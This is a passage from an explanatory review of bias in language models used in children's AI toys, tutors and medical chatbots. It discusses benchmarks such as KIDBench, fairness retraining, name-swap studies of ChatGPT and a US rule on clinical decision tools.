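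PIRG's 2026 report covered seven toys and also dealt mainly with sexual content and dangerous objects. It found that the filters of two toys became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). If filters against prejudice weaken in the same way, a toy that rejects a stereotype in its first reply might accept it half an hour later, and a test with single questions would miss this. Retailers have begun to react. Ulanoff's *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026) reports that Amazon is also imposing strict checks on new ones.

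The children's media organisation Common Sense Media tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. When researchers put an obvious stereotype to a toy, the reply often began with "That's not true" or "Let's be kind to everyone". Common Sense Media rated fairness a "moderate risk", the mildest of its eight ratings for these toys.

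That rating is weak evidence that the toys are fair, because rejecting an open insult is easy and most of the bias in tutors and bedtime stories appears when nobody has mentioned a stereotype. The organisation's reasons for concern are also general. It writes that speech recognition "may" work less well for some children and that training data "may" misrepresent some cultures, but it did not compare how the toys treated different children.

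### Questions worded as a child would ask them

Researchers can ask a model far more questions than a journalist can ask a toy. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench, which contains 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask. The questions are split evenly among ten categories, one of which is hate, bias and identity attacks. One of the researchers based them on online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology judged the questions representative of children's concerns.

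Each question has a plain version and one with an implicit cue that the user is a child. For example, one plain question is "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?", and in the cued version the user has just praised a school friend's funny-looking drawing. A third condition pairs the plain question with an instruction that the user is a child aged 7 to 11. The 13 models included GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are smaller, cheaper models that a toy maker might choose.

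An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six measures, using additional rules for each category. Suppose a child asks whether it is true that children from another country are dirty. The general measures would apply roughly like this:

| Measure | What a good answer would do |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Say that the claim is false |
| Suitability for the age | Explain why in simple, concrete words |
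| Emotional support | Correct the claim without shaming the child for asking |
| Moral guidance | Encourage respect for the other children |
| Boundaries | Suggest a trusted adult if someone is being bullied |
| Cultural fit | Suit the country the child lives in, if the model knows it |

A bare refusal would do badly on most of these. It avoids repeating the insult but doesn't tell the child whether the insult is true.

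Without any cue that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Implicit cues raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 4.98. The scores without a cue are low partly because the judge marked answers down for being unsuitable for a child even though nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was one. They still suggest that a general chatbot in a toy may give unsuitable answers if its instructions don't say that the user is a child.

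These averages are a poor measure of how models respond to prejudice. Questions about prejudice make up a tenth of the total, so a model that scored a full point lower on them would lose only 0.1 points overall. The judge may also give higher scores to models from its own family. DeepSeek's model had the highest score without cues, although the judge was stricter on average than the six alternatives Arif and colleagues considered.

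KIDBench also includes 100 scenarios in which a language model plays a child who keeps asking follow-up questions. Answer quality fell by up to 0.96 points during these conversations, which fits PIRG's finding that some toys' filters weaken over time.

An earlier benchmark, *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025), tests how chatbots respond to attempts to get harmful help. It uses 200 prompts adapted from existing collections of adversarial prompts and rewritten for two age bands, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. The subjects range from pranks on classmates to violence, drugs and self-harm. People labelled each answer on a scale from 0 to 5, covering responses from direct refusal to full compliance and distinguishing a clear warning from a vague "I can't help with that". *Safe-Child-LLM* tested models from eight families, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and reports serious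 failures, including weak refusals and partial compliance, particularly in emotionally charged exchanges.

A scale built around refusal suits questions about how to hurt someone, but it is much less suitable when a child asks whether girls are worse at maths, because that child needs an answer. In KIDBench, refusing without offering guidance counts as a failure, and the judge found this failure in 25% of answers to questions without a cue.

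### Answering prejudice and treating children equally

A toy can respond well to prejudice and still treat children unequally. If it told every child that girls are as good at science as boys, it would pass a test that asks about girls and science, even if it gave Max a full explanation of volcanoes and told Maya only that they are very hot. Conversely, a toy could treat all children alike and still answer them badly, for example by repeating the same insult about immigrants to each of them.

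Most of the evidence from toys and child-style prompts concerns what models say in reply. Common Sense Media's researchers tested how toys respond to stereotypes, and KIDBench includes questions about hate and identity, but neither test varied the child's race, sex or family income while keeping the question the same. Tests of tutors and bedtime stories did vary such details, though they used typed prompts rather than toys.

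KIDBench also allows a comparison by language. Arif and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate the 500 plain questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and native speakers checked the translations. Answers in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in the other three languages, while Hindi did not differ significantly from English. The drop in Urdu was especially clear in small models such as Llama-3.2-3B, while several stronger models did at least as well in other languages as in English. A child who speaks Urdu could therefore get worse answers from a small model, although the test questions didn't indicate that a child was asking.

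The results by country are harder to interpret. The researchers told each model, in English, that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, and the judge scored how well the answer suited that country. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for Pakistan or India. But the judge applied separate rules for each country, so the gap may reflect easier rules for Nigeria rather than better answers for Nigerian children.

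In a partial comparison with an unidentified user, the judge found most kinds of failure less often when an implicit cue suggested that a child was asking, but the share of answers with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. Adapting to a child may have made the answers somewhat less accurate. However, the cue also added details that a model could get wrong, and a judge may treat a simplification as an error.

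Extending KIDBench to compare boys with girls would require little new material, because the instruction that states the child's age could also state the child's sex. If the difference between a model's scores for boys and girls had a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, 500 questions would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.09 points (1.96/√500). The 50 questions on hate and identity would give an estimate only to within about 0.28 points, so they could miss a moderate difference on that subject.

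### Whether the toy understands the child

All of these prompts reach the model as correct text. A toy first has to convert speech to text, and if it makes more errors with one child's speech than another's, the children will get different answers even when the model treats both alike. Common Sense Media's researchers often had to repeat themselves, and background noise interfered with the toys. The organisation warns that recognition can be worse for children with accents, dialects or speech that is still developing, but it gives no error rates for these groups.

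The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaces with wrong ones, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds and N the number of words the child said. Suppose a child says "my three brothers are going to nana's house", and the software writes "my free brothers going to bananas house". It has replaced two words and left out one of eight, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Many young children pronounce "three" as "free", and so do speakers of some English dialects, so a toy that fails on this sound could mark a correct answer in a counting game as wrong.

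The word error rate counts every word equally, although some matter far more than others. If a child says "I'm not allowed peanuts" and the software drops "not", the error rate is only 25%, but the model receives the opposite of what the child said. A fair comparison would look at the toy's replies as well as the transcripts.

Age can also distort a comparison between accents. Speech recognition software might get 30% of words wrong for five-year-olds and 10% for ten-year-olds, whatever their accent. If four-fifths of the recordings in one accent came from five-year-olds and the rest from ten-year-olds, the error rate for that accent would be 26%. If the proportions were reversed for another accent, its rate would be 14%. The 12-point gap would come entirely from the children's ages, though it would look like bias against an accent.

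## Attempts to reduce the bias

A developer who finds a bias can retrain the model, change its instructions or change the information it receives about the user. Any of these changes can narrow a gap between groups without helping anyone. For example, a triage chatbot that sent every patient to hospital would treat all groups equally. Developers therefore have to measure both the gap and the quality of the answers, before and after a change.

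Few medical studies have tried to reduce bias. Of the 24 studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed, seven tested a way to do so, and six of those reported less bias. Three of the seven adjusted versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that mainly classifies text. The other four changed the prompt. For one of these four, the only result the review lists is a possible age bias in GPT-4's advice on urgent care.

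### Training a model to answer every patient alike

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, retrained four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two medical models, Meditron 7B and OpenBioLLM 8B. They used preference optimisation, a form of post-training in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Instead of asking people which answer they preferred, the researchers used a larger "teacher" model, Google's Gemini, and an automatic comparison:

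1. Gemini answered a medical question that did not mention the patient's race or gender. This was the reference answer.
2. A program picked a race, ethnicity or gender at random, and Gemini worked it into the question without changing the medical content.
3. The small model answered the new question twice.
4. Another model converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The answer closer to the reference won.
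5. The researchers repeated this for about 1,500 questions, mostly adapted from EquityMedQA, and trained the small model on the resulting pairs.

The training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model finds the losing answer more likely than the winner:

loss = −ln σ(a − b − γ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here a is the average log-probability per token of the winning answer, multiplied by a constant β, and b is the same for the losing answer. The margin γ is the amount by which a should exceed b. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5, and the averages start at −1.0 for the winner and −0.8 for the loser. Then a = −2.0 and b = −1.6, and the loss is −ln σ(−0.9), or about 1.24. If training moves the averages to −0.7 and −1.3, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.7), or about 0.40.

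Before training, the researchers asked the models whether a patient needed a scan and compared the probability of a "yes" across groups. For OpenBioLLM, the largest difference between two groups exceeded 15 percentage points on six of ten questions and reached 35 points on one. For Llama and Gemma, it exceeded 15 points on two of the ten.

After training, the gaps shrank for every model, although the paper gives the new sizes only in charts. On the Q-Pain cases, Meditron had shown statistically significant differences between groups for two kinds of pain, and it no longer did. Some differences in triage ratings remained, but they were small enough to be due to chance.

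The researchers also tested whether reducing the bias lowered accuracy, and found no major loss on 500 questions about biomedical research abstracts. But those questions are unlike the ones patients ask, and the researchers do not report whether the answers to the pain and triage cases became more or less correct.

A more specific risk is that the training rewards a model for answering as if it had not read the patient's race or gender. The researchers warn against training on questions where race or gender matters, such as those about pregnancy complications. But the model may still learn to ignore these details in general, and then miss that an oxygen monitor can overestimate a Black patient's oxygen level. Questions like those used for the DiffAware score would test for this.

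The method also can't correct a mistake in the reference answer. If Gemini had recommended the race-based kidney formula, the training would have rewarded the small model for repeating that advice to everyone.

In a further experiment, each model acted as its own teacher, and the gaps shrank almost as much. This suggests that the models mainly learned to be consistent with an answer given without demographic details, and did not need a fairer teacher to do so. The researchers acknowledge that the winning answer in a pair is not necessarily the fairer one.

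Training a model for a goal other than fairness has less predictable effects on bias. For instance, when researchers trained a tutoring model to teach better, some gaps between groups shrank and others grew.

### Changing the name on real ChatGPT messages

Commercial chatbots go through much more post-training, and usually only the developer can compare a model before and after it. A team at OpenAI made this comparison in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to people a program ranks, such as job applicants. The researchers studied names because ChatGPT often stores them. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

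Researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from paying ChatGPT users and removed personal details. A model sorted the messages into 66 tasks, including identifying medical symptoms, solving maths problems and writing stories. OpenAI's models then answered each message as if the user had, for example, a typically female or male name. The researchers used only opening messages because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

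To avoid exposing private chats to human readers, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers and reported only totals and general descriptions. The human raters who checked GPT-4o's judgments saw only messages from two public collections.

When GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was shown which answer had gone to the woman, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and asked it whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom.

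Chance can also produce a stereotyped pair. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model gives education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest:

- The woman gets education and the man engineering in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs.
- The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs.
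- The net rate is 36 − 16 = 20%.

Eloundou and colleagues report net rates, the difference between the two rates, so random variation largely cancels out. If names made no difference, the net rate would be zero.

For all six models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks and highest on story writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race.

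The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but only at 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white users and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users. Models from other companies did not match human ratings substantially better overall.

To measure the effect of post-training, the researchers tested four models already trained to follow instructions, before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes became roughly 3 to 12 times less common on 19 tasks, which were chosen partly because they showed bias. This is strong evidence that the later stages of training reduced this kind of bias, although other changes made at the same time may have contributed.

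Part of the reduction in bias may come from better answers in general. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini responded to "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for a user named Melissa and a remark about chromosomes for one named Anthony. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. When a model can answer a question correctly, its response is less likely to depend on the user's name. This would also explain why stories, which have no correct answer, remained the most biased task.

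The finding seems to conflict with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' suggestion that human ratings in post-training cause worse answers for people with little schooling. Both could be right if post-training reduces stereotypes linked to names but also teaches a model to give worse answers to people who write in a dialect or in weak English. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't detect bias related to how people write or what they write about. They also tested only English messages, two genders and four racial groups.

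### Adding or removing information

A hospital or school that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt. OpenAI's study happened to produce evidence that this might reduce bias. ChatGPT could receive a user's name from its memory or from a profile the user had written, and stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory. The profile came with instructions telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. This may partly explain the difference, but the two features could also differ in other ways.

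In some tests, telling a model to ignore demographic details did not remove the bias. In the triage test with children, adding small details about race or housing still changed the urgency rating. In peer support, racial gaps in GPT-4's empathy remained when it was told to ignore the writer's identity, but were no longer significant when it was told to consider it. Cultural prompting brought models closer to the values of most countries but further from those of others.

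Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng (2024), in *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare*, tested the effect of stating the patient's demographics. In one of their six tasks, a model read a patient's hospital notes and predicted whether the risk of death within a year was low or high. They had balanced the sample so that outcomes were about equally common in each group.

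The first gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model predicted low risk for Black patients and for white patients. The second is the same difference among only the patients whose correct label was low risk. A minus sign means that the model gave Black patients this favourable prediction less often.

| Model and information | Accuracy | Gap, all patients | Gap, low-risk patients |
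|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, demographics not stated | 77.0% | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4, demographics stated | 79.0% | −7.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4, with guidelines from the web | 66.7% | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, demographics not stated | 72.6% | −11.5 | −3.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, demographics stated | 50.8% | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, demographics not stated | 73.0% | −8.3 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, demographics stated | 72.2% | −17.6 | −8.0 |

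Stating the demographics nearly halved Claude's overall gap, but its accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. Llama's gap doubled, while its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4's results changed only slightly. A hospital that looked only at the overall gap would conclude that the change had helped Claude.

The paper's table of gaps has no confidence intervals. The test used 500 notes, and even if half had come from Black patients and half from white patients, the gaps for all patients would have a margin of error of up to about 9 points. The gaps for low-risk patients, who made up about half the sample, would have a margin of up to about 12 points. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, although Llama's gap of 17.6 points is harder to attribute to chance.

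For the third GPT-4 row, the researchers had the model search the web, write a short guide from the top ten results and then make its prediction. The racial gap almost disappeared, but accuracy fell by ten points. When they used the same method to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 90 days, the gap was 12.1 points, compared with 10.5 without the guide.

The guidelines worked much better on medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62% to 86% on questions about Black patients and from 84% to 88% on those about white patients, narrowing the gap from 22 percentage points to 2. But a search can find the answers to exam questions, and one of the retrieved pages came from a site that helps students prepare for the exam.

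Real cases require judgement about how a guideline applies. In one case, the model found accurate guidance on how schizophrenia affects speech, then applied it to a transcript of someone complaining to a landlord about a leak. It treated short, repetitive sentences as symptoms and diagnosed schizophrenia in a person with bipolar disorder. The prompt had stated that the text was a transcript of speech, and people often repeat themselves when they speak.

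### Why removing the label is not enough

Deleting the word "Black" from a prompt leaves other cues to race in the text. Zhou and colleagues asked models to guess a speaker's race from two kinds of transcript. GPT-4 was right 75% and 79% of the time, and Llama 3 about 60% and 62%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude refused to guess, but it may have been able to.

Llama's reasons for inferring race included "ain't", "gonna", informal sentences and anger about a leak. An expert on African American English told the researchers that even the model's claims about dialect were wrong. So a model can infer race from stereotypes, whether or not its guess is correct.

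A simple calculation shows how much bias could remain. Suppose a model recommends a test for 60% of patients it takes for white and 40% of those it takes for Black. If the label states their race, the gap is 20 points. Now remove the label, and suppose the model guesses correctly 77% of the time for both groups:

- White patients get the test 0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 40 = 55.4% of the time.
- Black patients get it 0.77 × 40 + 0.23 × 60 = 44.6% of the time.

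The gap falls to 10.8 points, a little over half its original size. It would fall to 2 points with 55% accuracy, the best result for guessing a patient's gender in *The Medium is the Message*. Removing a label therefore helps more when the remaining text contains few clues to it, and less in a long conversation or a detailed medical record.

This calculation assumes that the model acts on its guess, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the model could also respond to the dialect directly. Swapping a model's internal states, another possible remedy, had no measurable effect on the stereotype in the bedtime story experiment.

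### Newer models and reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers might make it less likely to let a patient's race affect its answer about a broken leg. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024), an earlier paper from the team that retrained the medical models, reports that such prompts can reduce bias. In the retraining experiment, combining these prompts with the new training gave the best results. Before retraining, however, Meditron still showed a significant gap for one kind of pain when it explained its answer.

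In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, on 12 sets of test questions. They scored each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less bias. Their overall score gives tests in areas such as medicine three times the weight of tests of general chatbots, because biased medical advice can do more harm. The table compares o4-mini with three standard models.

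| Model | Medical questions with demographic details | Medical questions with misleading cues | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Mekky and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better in medical support and worse in education. The evidence for both parts is weak. They tested only one reasoning model, o4-mini, which differs from the others in more than its reasoning. On the medical test that varied demographic details, Claude scored higher than o4-mini. The other medical test used cues such as a mistaken opinion, which could mislead a model about a patient from any group.

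The education result comes from the task in which a model chooses explanations for pupils. MAB and MDB, the measures used to score it, don't show how large a gap is, so the low score is weak evidence that o4-mini treated pupils very differently. Like reasoning, model size was not a reliable guide to fairness. Three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had almost the same average score in the high-risk areas.

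Reasoning did not reduce bias when models invented patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the race and gender of invented patients with published statistics, using 36,000 descriptions of American patients with 18 medical conditions written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For example, if 40% of real patients with a disease are Black but 60% of the invented ones are, the model overrepresents Black patients by 20 percentage points.

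| | GPT-4, earlier study | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Conditions with a racial error above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gender error above 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4. They took its figures from a 2024 study whose prompts did not always specify an American patient. The table is therefore better evidence that the problem persisted in reasoning models than that reasoning made it worse.

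Part of the error may come from the task, because each request is for one patient, and a model that always describes the most typical patient will produce a very uneven set. This could explain why both models exaggerated whichever gender was more common among real patients, but it does not explain an excess of Black patients with high blood pressure, because most Americans with that condition are not Black.

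The models may have confused a group's risk with its share of the patients. In a town with 600 white and 130 Black residents, a condition that affected 40% of the white residents and 50% of the Black residents would have 240 white patients and only 65 Black patients, despite the higher risk for Black residents. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning cited associations such as "more prevalent in" when the model chose a patient's race, but never used actual figures. More reasoning would not correct this mistake if each step relied on the same association.

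These descriptions matter most to medical students who learn from invented cases. They do not show that either model gives Black patients worse advice, and both models are now old. Newer models have done better on some tests. GPT-5.2, for instance, had the smallest differences in school counselling. But models of the same generation still vary widely, so testing a model is a better guide to its bias than its release date.

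Even if reasoning reduces bias, many users may not benefit from it. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. A hospital that tests a model at its highest setting may get results that do not apply to the setting its patients use.

### Testing as a duty

Developers often decide for themselves whether to test for bias. The review by Omar and colleagues cites a survey of AI tools for clinical decisions that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. None of the tools included an evaluation of whether outcomes were fair across patient groups.

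OpenAI's 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness evaluation. The August update on GPT-5.6 added the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. These tests measure whether a model meets safety standards for teenagers, not whether it treats teenagers of different backgrounds equally.

In the United States, a federal rule issued in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". As issued, it applied to organisations that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals and insurers. They had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools used race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule did not require a particular test.

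Its definition covered tools that such an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. A language model that a hospital used to rank patients' messages by urgency would be covered. A consumer chatbot that someone at home asked about chest pain generally would not be, because no hospital or insurer would be using it. Tutors, story generators and toys are outside its scope.

The focus on inputs also works poorly for language models. A traditional risk calculator has a box for race, so a hospital can see that it uses race. A language model reads free text, and GPT-4 could often infer race from a transcript that didn't state it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to a hospital using such a model, but the hospital could not detect the risk from a list of the model's input fields. It would have to compare the model's answers for different patients.
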